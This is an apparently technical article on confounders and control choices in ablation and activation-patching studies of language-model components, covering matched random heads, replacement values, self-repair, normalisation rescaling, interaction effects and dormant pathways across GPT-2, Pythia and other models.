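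### Selecting on some prompts and testing on others

The largest estimated effect among 144 heads will look impressive even if no head has any effect. Suppose every true effect is zero, and the choice of prompts adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The five largest estimates will then average about 0.11 nats, but the same five heads will average about zero on new prompts.

Huang guarded against this by splitting the sequences in half before computing any effects, choosing the five heads on one half, and measuring their effect on the other. The held-out effect was 0.412 nats (95% interval 0.353 to 0.474). The ranking of all 144 heads also barely changed between the halves (rank correlation 0.974). If the five heads had been chosen because of noise, their held-out effect would have fallen towards that of an ordinary head.

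This step only protects against chance in which prompts were sampled. Both halves used the same four-word template, so a head that matters only because of a quirk in the template would still pass. Huang also used a single split and did not check whether another would have given different heads.

### Comparing with similar components

An effect of 0.412 nats is hard to interpret without knowing the effect of removing other heads. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and their average effect was 0.029 nats. Layer is a plausible confounder because four of the five candidates are in the first two layers, so Huang also drew 1,000 sets that matched the candidates by layer, with three heads from the first layer, one from the second and one from the last. These sets had an average effect of 0.051 nats, and the middle 90% ranged from 0.001 to 0.098. Matching on layer reduces the candidates'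 advantage from 0.383 to 0.361 nats, so layer explains very little of it.

Two details of the draw are easy to get wrong. A layer-matched set must exclude the candidates, or they will appear in their own control group. It must also use a different replacement for each candidate, or one head from the first layer could stand in for all three. The p-value is then

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of control sets and k is the number that do at least as well as the candidates. None of the 1,000 did, so p is 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

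That p-value is less impressive than it looks, because Huang chose the heads for their large effects, and effects hardly change from one half of the data to the other. Heads chosen this way will have larger effects than other heads in almost any model, whatever they compute. The result shows that heads differ in ways that persist across prompts. A researcher would learn more by choosing heads for some other property, such as attending in the induction pattern, because those heads could have ordinary effects.

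Comparing the heads' effects on two tasks is a stricter test, because heads can have large effects without affecting copying more than addition. The table shows Huang's results for both models.

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on copying | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| Effect of the five selected heads on copying (nats) | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Effect of random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Effect of layer-matched heads | 0.051 | 0.054 |
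| Selected heads: effect on copying minus effect on addition | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Random heads: effect on copying minus effect on addition | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| p-value for the difference between tasks | 0.078 | 0.001 |

In GPT-2 small, the middle 90% of random sets had differences between tasks of −0.130 to 0.163, a range that includes the candidates' 0.139. Huang had committed in advance to reporting a larger rerun whatever the result. The candidates still beat both kinds of control set on copying in that rerun, but the difference between tasks shrank to 0.056. A functional claim about these heads fails at this point, even though their held-out effect was eight times that of layer-matched heads.

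The selected heads in DistilGPT2 pass the same test easily, but three of the five are again in the first layer, where induction heads cannot form. So even if a head is specific to copying when compared with one other task, that is not enough to show that it copies.

Huang did not match controls to candidates on output size or activity. To do so, a researcher would run the unmodified model on the test prompts, record each head's average output norm and how often it is active, and draw controls from the same layer with similar values. Small models have few suitable heads. The first layer of GPT-2 small has nine heads excluding the three candidates, so sorting them into five groups by output size leaves about two per group. The researcher must then accept looser matches, and should report how much the candidates and controls still differ.

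For larger circuits, the type of component matters as well. Circuits can include MLP blocks, the layers that process each token separately between the attention layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks make up about 4% of the components but as much as 41% of a circuit in Li and Subramani's study, so a purely random control would consist mostly of attention heads. Li and Subramani therefore match their controls on both the number and the type of components. This is not always possible. By their counts, one addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B consists of about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, which leaves too few for a matching control.

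### How the matching variable changes the verdict

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, compared the same heads with two kinds of matched control and sometimes reached different conclusions. They searched Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images, for heads that attend to the part of an image that a question is about. They built 12 sets of 100 heads, varying the images used to find the heads (comics or photographs), whether the question identified a picture by position or by description, and which tokens' attention they read.

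The researchers ran two tests on each set of heads. In the masking test, they stopped the heads from attending to the image and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell, then subtracted the fall when the image showed none of the possible answers. In the steering test, they forced the heads' attention onto the picture that contained the answer, then onto a wrong picture, and compared the probability of the right answer in the two cases.

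Some control sets contained random heads from the same layers. For others, each replacement head also had to come from the same fifth of heads when ranked by attention to images. With 20 control sets of each kind, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which means that the discovered set beat all 20. Four of the 12 sets show how the verdicts moved:

| How the researchers found the heads | Steering, matched on layer | Steering, matched on layer and attention | Masking, matched on layer | Masking, matched on layer and attention |
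|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comics, position, question tokens | 0.33 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Photographs, position, last token | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Photographs, description, question tokens | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Photographs, description, answer tokens | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.095 | 0.048 |

None of the 12 sets steered the model better than all of its layer-matched controls, but four beat all of their attention-matched controls. A researcher who had used only attention-matched controls could have reported that these four sets have a special ability to steer the model. In the masking test, the choice of controls changed the result for only the set found from photographs, descriptions and answer tokens. That set beat all of its attention-matched controls, but one layer-matched control did at least as well.

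Confounding bias is the strength of the confounder times its imbalance, which helps to explain the masking results. The discovered heads attend to images three to six times as much as the random sets do, so the imbalance is large. But the strength seems to be close to zero, because the 100 heads that attend most to images scored −0.002 on masking, while the best discovered set scored 0.126. If attention to images has no effect on the masking score, matching on it removes no bias.

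Attention to images also hardly predicts steering among the random sets, where several measures of it together explain 3% of the variation. The verdicts on steering therefore probably changed because a rank among 20 random sets is unstable, not because a confounder was removed. Steering scores can run from −1 to 1, and random sets drawn from identical layers differed by as much as 1.1. This explanation is tentative because the random sets cover a narrower range of image attention than the discovered ones.

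Kadir and Sonntag point out that two other 2026 papers on such heads each used a single random control set. Single layer-matched sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84 on steering, so the same heads can appear to succeed or fail depending on which set is drawn. For their two strongest masking results, Kadir and Sonntag drew 250 layer-matched sets. Both discovered sets beat all 250 by more than 17 standard deviations. Both results also survive correction for having tested 12 sets. Masking 400 random heads scored only 0.025, so the number of masked heads does not explain the effect.

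### Random directions of equal length

If the component is a direction in activation space, there is no fixed list of other components to match it with, so researchers often use a random direction of the same length as the control. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) used this control to study why Llama 3.3 70B answers some mildly awkward requests with a clarifying question. The candidate direction was the average activation on prompts that led to a clarifying question minus the average on the other prompts. Jalal-Kamali fitted it on 50 prompts, tested it on another 50, and then swapped the halves.

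Ablating a direction means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it:

new activation = h − (h · v)v

Here h is the activation, v is the direction scaled to length 1, and h · v measures how far h extends along v. Applying this ablation at all 80 layers reduced the number of prompts that drew a clarifying question from 21 to 9 of 50 in one half and from 23 to 5 of 50 in the other. Ablating a random direction left the counts nearly unchanged, at 19 and 23, even though it altered the wording of 42 of the 50 answers in the first half and 44 in the second.

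This rules out the explanation that removing any direction would stop the clarifying questions. The disturbances can still differ in size, because v always has length 1 and the amount removed depends on h · v. On average, a random direction in a space of 8,192 dimensions captures 1/8,192 of an activation's squared length. At the layer where Jalal-Kamali fitted the direction, the typical activation had a length of 12.1, so the random ablation would remove a component of length about 0.13. A direction fitted to differences between prompts probably captures more, and ablating the one Jalal-Kamali fitted changed the wording of all 100 answers.

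A stricter control would use many random directions, chosen so that activations extend as far along them as along the fitted direction. Matching the vectors' lengths is appropriate when a researcher adds a multiple of v to the activation, as Jalal-Kamali did in a separate experiment, because the length then determines the size of the change.

### Repeating the ablation with other replacement values

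Huang used only zero ablation, and lists mean and resample ablation as checks still to be done. The replacement value determines what the ablation removes. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the chosen prompts and keep what is constant. Suppose a head adds the same vector on every prompt of a task, perhaps as a signal that a name comes next. Zeroing the head removes the signal and may do great damage, but mean ablation changes nothing because the head's mean output is that same vector. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes the same problem for a part of the network whose output is constant and non-zero on the task.

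The choice of prompts to average over is therefore part of the method. A commenter on the post *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* objected that "mean ablation" is underspecified without it, since averaging over ordinary web text might work much like zero ablation, and the person who replied agreed. Averaging over prompts that should all be completed with a name tests what the component contributes beyond the information that a name comes next.

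Zhang and Nanda compared resample ablation with added noise. Miller and colleagues later examined more variations in method. They listed six choices in the design of an ablation, including the replacement value, and found that no two of seven earlier studies made them all the same way. They then varied these choices while testing published circuits. A common test ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

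The most extreme case is a circuit that Nanda and colleagues found in the language model Pythia 2.8B for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. They used mean ablation outside the circuit. Under resample ablation, the share of correct answers fell to zero, according to the accompanying post, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*. Guessing would get about a third right, so the resampled activations may have supplied information about a different athlete and pushed the model towards the wrong sport. The post notes that the result does not refute Nanda and colleagues, who wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not find the full circuit.

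Single components are also sensitive to the replacement value. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) searched for the constant that does the least damage as a replacement for a component's activation. They tested GPT-2 small on working out which of two people receives something. For the median component, this constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeros, 33.0% as much as the mean and 17.7% as much as resampling. All four methods remove everything that the activation reveals about the particular prompt, so Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from the other three to replacement values that give later layers misleading information. On a narrow task, their constant could instead understate a component's importance, since it can supply information that all the prompts share.

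Li and Subramani (2026) got more reassuring results when they repeated their main experiments with mean ablation, which replaces each component's activation with its average over altered versions of the prompts. For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97. Their necessity score is the extra accuracy lost by ablating the circuit instead of its matched control, as a fraction of the original accuracy. For one method of finding circuits, the score averaged 0.56 with zero ablation and 0.59 with mean ablation. For another, it averaged 0.11 and 0.14. Individual scores changed more. With the second method, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 0.08 with zero ablation to 0.15 with mean ablation.

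These findings can be reconciled. Li and Subramani ablated the circuit, which is at most about a tenth of the components, while the test of the sports circuit replaced everything outside it. The necessity score also subtracts a control that receives the same kind of replacement, which cancels some of the damage the replacement value would do in any component. Some of the agreement may be a floor effect, because a model that has lost most of its MLP blocks will probably fail whatever values replace them. Li and Subramani's comparison also left out resampling, which reduced the sports circuit's score to zero.

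A researcher should run at least zero, mean and resample ablation on both the candidates and their controls. If ablating the candidates has a larger effect than ablating the controls under all three methods, an odd replacement value is unlikely to explain the difference. If the difference appears only with zero ablation, the component may supply something constant that the task needs, or the zeros may have disturbed the later layers. In either case, the result doesn't support the claim that the component computes something different for each prompt.

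### Variables to leave unadjusted

Controlling for a variable that the ablation changes can ruin a comparison. Suppose a copying head improves the prediction only through later layers that use its output. To control for general disruption, a researcher measures how much each ablation changes the later layers, and compares labelled heads with other heads whose ablation causes equal change. This removes the effect that passes through the later layers, so the estimate can fall to zero even though the head does copy.

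Discarding prompts after the ablation has the same fault. If an ablation raises the loss by 0.80 nats on 50 prompts and leaves it unchanged on another 50, the average increase is 0.40 nats. If the researcher then drops 40 of the first 50 prompts because the ablated model's output on them looks broken, the average over the remaining 60 is only 0.13 nats.

Adjustment of this kind can even create a difference where none exists. Suppose that losing the copying function disrupts later layers by 1 unit without harming the prediction, while each unit of disruption from losing a head's other functions raises the loss by 0.20 nats. If removing a labelled head and removing another head both cause 3 units of disruption, only 2 of the labelled head's units come from other functions, so removing it raises the loss by 0.40 nats, compared with 0.60 for the other head. Labelled heads then look less harmful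 to remove by 0.20 nats, only because the researcher held the disruption equal.

Measuring matching variables in runs without any ablation keeps the ablation from affecting them. A head's layer is fixed by the architecture, so ablation can't change it. Kadir and Sonntag measured attention to images by running the unmodified model on 200 unrelated images.

Even a variable measured in an unmodified run can be wrong to match on if it results from the function under study. If copying heads have large outputs because copying requires them, output size is part of how copying has its effect, and matching on size removes some of that effect. If their outputs are large for other reasons, not matching on size biases the comparison. The ablation results alone cannot show which is true, so the researcher should report the comparison with and without matching on size. In the earlier hypothetical example,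 the labelled heads' advantage was 0.40 nats before matching on output size and 0.30 after, so a claim that needs an advantage of only 0.30 nats does not depend on whether matching was correct.

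## The confounders that ablation studies usually leave unmeasured

The same confounder can be measured in one study and unmeasured in another. A researcher can record every activation in a network, but, as *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out, the numbers have no obvious meaning. The researcher still has to define each relevant property before computing it. Some of these properties belong to several components together. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and a study that ablates one head at a time tests none of them.

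Interpretability researchers have already named the candidate confounders below, so a study could measure any of them. Most are collateral effects when the claim is about a single head, but some become strict confounders when a study compares labelled heads with other heads.

### Activations unlike any met in training

An unfamiliar activation can disrupt later layers, because training adjusted them only to the activations that earlier layers produce. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that an ablation may put a model into internal states that no input could produce. Replacing an activation with its mean is not always safer than replacing it with zero. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle, so that replacing both with their means puts them at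 the centre, a state they never otherwise reach.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to measure how far a replacement value lies from normal activations. They asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether short factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. If a neuron has activation a on a statement and a′ on its partner, the replacement value v has the dose

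dose = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′) / 2

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its normal activation, a dose of 0 sets it halfway between its activations on the two statements, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's activation. Doses outside this range push the activation beyond what either statement produces.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one. Replacing it with the mean, 5, gives a dose of 0 on both, where the dose is the distance from the mean, counted as positive towards the correct answer. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −5 on the true statement and 5 on the false one. Zeroing the neuron therefore removes its information about truth and also sets it far on the "false" side in both cases, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer on the true statement and the right answer on the false one.

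Mean ablation can overshoot too, because the dose gets large when a statement and its partner have nearly equal activations. Ahmad and colleagues checked this in GPT-2 small on indirect-object identification, the task of predicting who receives something. For example, the right answer is "Ann" after "When Ann and Bob went out, Bob gave a drink to". They examined two name movers, heads that copy the right name into the prediction. The median dose of mean ablation was close to 0 for both heads, but it fell outside the natural range on 40% of prompt pairs for one head and 8% for the other. The heads are in the same layer and do the same job, so a difference in their ablation effects could come partly from the difference in dose.

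Unnatural activations usually make a component look more important than it is, since a disturbance is more likely to harm a trained network than to improve it. Li and Janson's finding that zeros did far more damage than the best constant fits this pattern. The bias can also go the other way, as in the example of the false statement. The bias is a collateral effect in a claim about one component, but a strict confounder if labelled heads tend to receive more extreme doses than the comparison heads. Before ablating anything, the researcher can calculate the dose for each prompt from normal activations, then report the effect separately for prompts whose dose is within range. This requires paired prompts, and it checks one number at a time, so it would not detect that the centre of Mueller's circle is unnatural.

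### Rescaling by later normalisation

Before a model turns the residual stream into predictions, it divides the stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length. The outputs of different components often point in similar directions, so removing one usually shortens the stream. The factor is then smaller, so everything that remains is larger after normalisation than it would be without the removal.

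Rushing and Nanda work out the consequence for a word's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. They call the amount that a head's own output adds to the right word's logit its direct effect. For a head with no later components except the normalisation step,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the right word has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ablation removes all of it. If S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. This drop is less than half of the head's contribution, even though normalisation enlarged the stream by only 2%.

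Rushing and Nanda tested this in Pythia-160M, a small model where the attention heads and MLP block of each layer work in parallel, so a head in the last layer is followed only by the final normalisation. They examined one such head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Ablating the head caused the normalisation to enlarge the residual stream on 91% of these tokens with resampled activations, 99% with the mean and 100% with zeros. Zeroing another head in that layer sometimes raised the logit of the right word even though the head had been supporting it. Across several models, rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because individual tokens gave extreme percentages, which they had to cap between 0 and 100.

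Rescaling tends to hide part of what a head does. But it multiplies every word's logit, so it raises the right word's probability only when that word's logit is already higher than those of the main alternatives. When a researcher ablates an earlier head, rescaling also changes the input to every later layer, and the direction of that effect is harder to predict.

Rescaling is another collateral effect of ablation. To measure it, the researcher records the scaling factor S in the normal and ablated runs, then repeats the ablation with S fixed at its normal value. The difference between the effects of the two ablations is due to rescaling. When comparing heads, the researcher can also record how closely each head's output aligns with the rest of the residual stream in normal runs. Removing a closely aligned head shortens the stream more, so alignment could be a strict confounder if it differs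 between labelled and other heads.

### Other components that compensate

Interpretability researchers use the term self-repair for cases in which later components make up for part of an ablation. Rushing and Nanda define it as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the ablated head's direct effect

If removing a head takes away a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, including the effect of rescaling.

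McGrath and colleagues measured compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual recall prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with activations from other prompts, then measured how much each later layer's direct effect changed. In some cases a later attention layer contributed more than before. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the model's top-ranked word, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected was the cause of compensation.

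Rushing and Nanda found that compensation also occurs when only one head is ablated, in several model families and on ordinary text. The amount varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the effect that was lost, so ablating a useful head improved the prediction. Part of the compensation came from a few later neurons whose output had been counteracting the head's and became weaker in that direction once the head was removed. For one head in Llama-7B, the strongest of these neurons made up for at least 10% of the direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The neurons responsible varied between prompts, and Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

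Ahmad and colleagues disagree. They argue that the apparent repair is a coupling that already exists before the ablation. In each of their four models, one or two neurons carried just over half of the model's preference for the right answer. They set these neurons to various doses and measured how much 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to that preference. A direction's contribution is the amount by which the right answer's lead shrinks when the direction takes the value it has on the partner statement. They propose that

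contribution = own part + slope × dose

The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. It was negative for 52 of those 68, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights. In the normal model, one counterweight, a neuron in Gemma-2-9B, reduced the right answer's lead on true statements by 1.42 logits. The fitted line puts the neuron's contribution at −0.33 at a dose of 0, where the earlier neurons no longer distinguish true from false. Losing the signal therefore ended most of the neuron's opposition but did not make it support the right answer. The neuron did that only when the researchers pushed the signal towards the opposite answer, and it contributed 0.47 at a dose of −1.

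A toy example from McGrath and colleagues shows why this difference matters for functional claims. One component supplies x, a later component supplies f, and the output is x + f. In the cancelling network, f is always −x, so the output is always zero. In the repairing network, f is zero while x has its normal value, but supplies the missing amount if a researcher sets x to zero. Setting x to zero leaves the output unchanged in both networks, even though the first component supplies the entire output of the repairing network before the ablation and never affects the output of the cancelling one.

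The dose experiments are good evidence for a standing coupling on the task that Ahmad and colleagues studied. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a typical error of 9% of a direction's range. If a direction had switched on only after the signal disappeared, its response should have bent. The size of the slope also correlated with how closely the later direction's input weights matched the earlier neuron's output, a match they calculated without running the model. In GPT-2 small, they ablated two name movers and found the same pattern in seven of the ten later heads in the known circuit for the task.

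These results do not show that the coupling is the only mechanism. They come mainly from true-or-false judgements read at one token, while the earlier studies covered factual recall and ordinary text. Curves predicted the half doses better than straight lines did, and the lines stopped fitting most directions beyond a dose of −1. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. This does not contradict the earlier figure of 30%, because they swapped activations instead of deleting them. Swapping need not shorten the stream, and they say that their figure does not apply to deletion.

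A linear response also doesn't show whether a later component takes over the lost job. That depends on the component's contribution at a dose of 0, when the signal is missing. If the contribution is positive, the component is doing useful work, and "backup" is a fair description even if its response is perfectly linear. If the contribution is zero or negative, the component has merely stopped opposing the right answer.

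On both accounts, a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component lacks a function. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about studies that only need to decide which components belong to a circuit, because components differ so much in importance that partial repair will mostly affect borderline cases. They also report, from informal observation, that induction heads do not seem to be repaired. Compensation may therefore be less of a problem when studying a copying head than when studying a name mover.

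Compensation is a collateral effect because it follows the ablation. To measure it, the researcher records every later component's direct effect with and without the ablation and adds up the changes. Matching heads on this total would be a mistake, because the ablation produces it. But if Ahmad and colleagues are right, the coupling exists in the intact model, and a researcher can estimate part of it from the weights. The coupling could then be a strict confounder in a comparison of heads, and researchers could legitimately match on it.

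### Effects that depend on the state of other components

Redundancy can hide a component's effect even if no other component changes to compensate for its loss. Mueller borrows an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Similarly, suppose two neurons each send a signal of 1 to a later neuron whose output cannot exceed 1. Ablating either neuron alone leaves the output at 1, while ablating both reduces it to 0.

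Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, where the effects of similar components usually add up. He contrasted it with backup heads, which start to matter only when another component is missing, and which a researcher can find by ablating the known components first. For simultaneous causes, he recommended searching over groups of components, and adding a component's activation where it is normally absent to see whether the behaviour appears.

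Redundancy is one case of a wider problem, which Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, analyse for activation patching. In its most common form, a researcher runs the model on a normal prompt but gives one component the activation it had on a corrupted prompt. The resulting drop in performance is an estimate of what statisticians call the natural indirect effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that it contains two parts:

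natural indirect effect = pure indirect effect + interaction

To measure the pure indirect effect, the researcher runs the opposite experiment, restoring the component's normal activation on the corrupted prompt and measuring how much performance improves. The difference between the two results is the interaction, which measures how far the component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. The interaction can be large, as in a hypothetical network that succeeds only if both the head and the rest of the network have their normal activations, or one that succeeds if either does.

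| | Network that needs both | Network that needs either |
|---|---|---|
| Normal prompt | 1 | 1 |
| Normal prompt, head corrupted | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted prompt, head restored | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted prompt | 0 | 0 |
| **Natural indirect effect** | **1** | **0** |
| **Pure indirect effect** | **0** | **1** |
| **Interaction** | **1** | **−1** |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these quantities for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of indirect-object prompts. Each corrupted prompt contained three different names. The outcome was the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. One name mover had the largest pure indirect effect of any head, 2.575, but its interaction was −2.281. Its natural indirect effect, the sum of the two, was therefore only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. Ordinary patching would have measured only this smaller effect, about a ninth of the head's effect on its own.

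Ranking heads by the pure effect causes a different problem because it misses most of the nine circuit heads that help detect which name appears twice. These heads have almost no pure effect, since restoring one achieves little while the others remain corrupted. Only one of the nine is among the top 26 heads by pure effect, whereas all nine are among the top 26 by natural indirect effect. The known circuit has 26 heads.

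Interactions between groups of heads can also be large. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered it by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been ablated. Calling these heads helpful or harmful would be misleading without saying whether the circuit was intact.

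Tests of this kind also bear on the dispute about compensation. Ablating one supposed backup head in the intact model raised the logit difference by 0.36, but ablating it after the name movers had been ablated lowered the difference by 0.24. The head had therefore begun to help, not just stopped hurting. Three other heads labeled as backups had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, so they did not act as backups in this test.

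Some of the disagreement about what patching measures is over terms. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that Pearl originally used "natural indirect effect" for the quantity they call pure. There is still a practical difference, because most studies corrupt a component in a normal run and so include the interaction. The size of the interaction depends on how much the corruption changes the component and the rest of the model, and on how non-linear the later layers are. When the corrupted prompts only swapped the two names, the natural and pure rankings of GPT-2 small's heads correlated at 0.919. With three different names the correlation was 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

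An interaction is part of the intervention effect, so it is neither a confounder in the strict sense nor an unwanted side effect of the ablation. But it misleads a researcher who takes that effect to be the component's own contribution. A positive interaction makes the component look more capable on its own than it is, and a negative one makes it look less capable. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction instead of trying to remove it. For one component, this requires the four runs in the table above. For two, the researcher ablates each separately and then both together. Mean ablation cannot separate the pure effect from the interaction, because no corrupted prompt gives the component its mean value.

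### Other functions of the same component

Ablating a head removes everything it does, so a researcher may attribute damage to the loss of copying when it comes from losing other functions. Huang tested five heads for this problem using a comparison with addition, and Li and Subramani tested entire circuits.

In one study, researchers ranked the attention heads and MLP blocks by estimated importance for each example of a task and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of components that made the top 10% for at least half of the examples. With EAP-IG, an automated ranking method, the circuit included 89% of a typical example's important components, so these components were consistent across examples.

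But the circuits were not specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of the other five tasks. With another ranking method, RelP, the gap was 5.4 points. The EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, compared with 0.23 between the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

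A matched random control cannot reveal this problem, because ablating components that matter for every task also does more damage than ablating random ones. Using smaller components helped in one respect. When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual MLP neurons, ablating a task's own circuit did far more damage than ablating another task's. But only about 4% of the neurons important to a typical example were then in the task's circuit, so the function could hardly be assigned to a fixed set of neurons.

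Ablating a component also removes any other functions it has, which makes it look more important for the named function than it is. This is a collateral effect if the claim is about one component. When a study compares heads, general usefulness is a strict confounder if it makes a head both more likely to get the label and more damaging to remove. A researcher can measure general usefulness by ablating each head on several tasks that don't need the named function and averaging the damage. If any of those tasks does need the function, matching heads on this average will remove part of the effect under study.

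### Relays

A component can also be essential to a function without performing it. Suppose an early head passes on information about word order that dozens of later heads use. Removing it will stop copying, along with many other computations. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects on the prediction, almost entirely through later layers. We would expect this pattern whether the early layers only relay information or do specialised work and pass on the results.

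Li and Subramani's circuits probably contain many relays or similarly general components. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for different tasks shared mostly MLP blocks, and the few attention heads they shared had general-purpose roles.

A researcher who suspects that a component is a relay can measure its effect on particular later components as well as on the final prediction. Mueller used this approach to study a feature (a direction in activation space that responds to a recognisable property of the text) that helps Pythia-70M continue numbered lists. An earlier study had used the model's prediction as the outcome and found nothing leading into the feature. Mueller instead used the feature's own activation as the outcome and found a chain of earlier features that detected single numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences.

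The first event in such a causal chain does not necessarily affect the last. In Mueller's example, a falling boulder causes a hiker to duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but it would be odd to say that the boulder saved the hiker's life. Similarly, an early head may change a copying head's activation, and the copying head may change the prediction, while the early head has no overall effect on the prediction.

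Relaying biases a functional claim because the component gets credit for work that other components do. Like extra functions, relaying is a collateral effect in a claim about one head and potentially a strict confounder in a comparison between heads. Path patching measures relaying most directly. The researcher changes a component's output only where one chosen later component receives it. If the output affects copying through one later head, the component may have a specialised role, but it is more likely to be a relay if the output also affects many unrelated computations through other routes.

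### Dormant pathways

When researchers alter a direction in activation space instead of a whole component, they can create a signal that the network never normally uses. Makelov and colleagues pointed out this problem in 2023. It can arise even in a component whose activation has only two numbers.

Suppose the first number is 1 if the prompt contains a repeated word and −1 if it does not, but later layers ignore this number. The second number is zero on every prompt, although later layers would respond if it changed. A researcher searching for a direction that represents repetition settles on the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. On a prompt with a repeated word, the activation is h = (1, 0), and ablating the direction gives

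h − (h · v)v = (1, 0) − (0.5, 0.5) = (0.5, −0.5)

The second number has changed from 0 to −0.5, and later layers respond to it. If any nonzero value there disrupts the prediction, the researcher will see the model get worse and conclude that it uses this direction to detect repetition. That conclusion is wrong, because the disruption comes from the second number, which carries no information about repetition, while the first number, which does carry it, has no effect on the prediction. Patching the direction from another prompt also makes the second number nonzero. If that prompt has no repeated word, its activation is (−1, 0), and replacing only the part along v produces (0, −1).

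The bias is a side effect of the intervention and makes the direction's role seem larger than it is. Ahmad and colleagues note that other researchers dispute that subspace patching works through such dormant pathways. The question is difficult partly because whether a pathway is dormant depends on the prompts. If the second number varies on other kinds of text, the network uses it, and a researcher might reasonably call the pathway part of the mechanism.

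Two further interventions would expose the problem in the example. The researcher could replace the whole activation with (−1, 0), which would not change the output because the second number stays at zero. The researcher could also ablate the two parts of the direction separately. Removing the first number has no effect, and the second number is already zero, so neither part accounts for the damage. In a real network, the researcher would need to work out from the later weights which parts of a direction can affect the output, and record how much those parts vary in normal runs.

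### Features shared by all the test prompts

Huang's four-word template is one example of a feature shared by all the prompts in a study, and word frequency could be another. If every prompt uses common words, a claim about copying in general may rest on a component that matters only for copying common words.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of word frequency on a copying task much like Huang's. They divided the vocabulary of the Pythia models into four bands by how often each token appears in the training data. In five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they used an automated method to find a circuit for prompts from each band and for a mixed control set. They ran each search three times, which gave 75 circuits.

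The circuits for different bands had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences seem to come from the search method choosing among interchangeable connections. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the circuits on the other bands, the connections specific to one band generally helped on the others too. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also produced different connections. A researcher who compared only the circuits' structure could have concluded that the models copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms.

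They checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one rule after one cue and another rule after a different cue. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different groups of components, and the tests found the difference. In the Pythia models, the tests could reliably detect only accuracy advantages of at least about 0.013 to 0.026, so smaller differences between bands may exist. The method of testing a circuit also affected the results. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every selected component, including those that the search rejected. Doing so raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections, and hid the differences between circuits.

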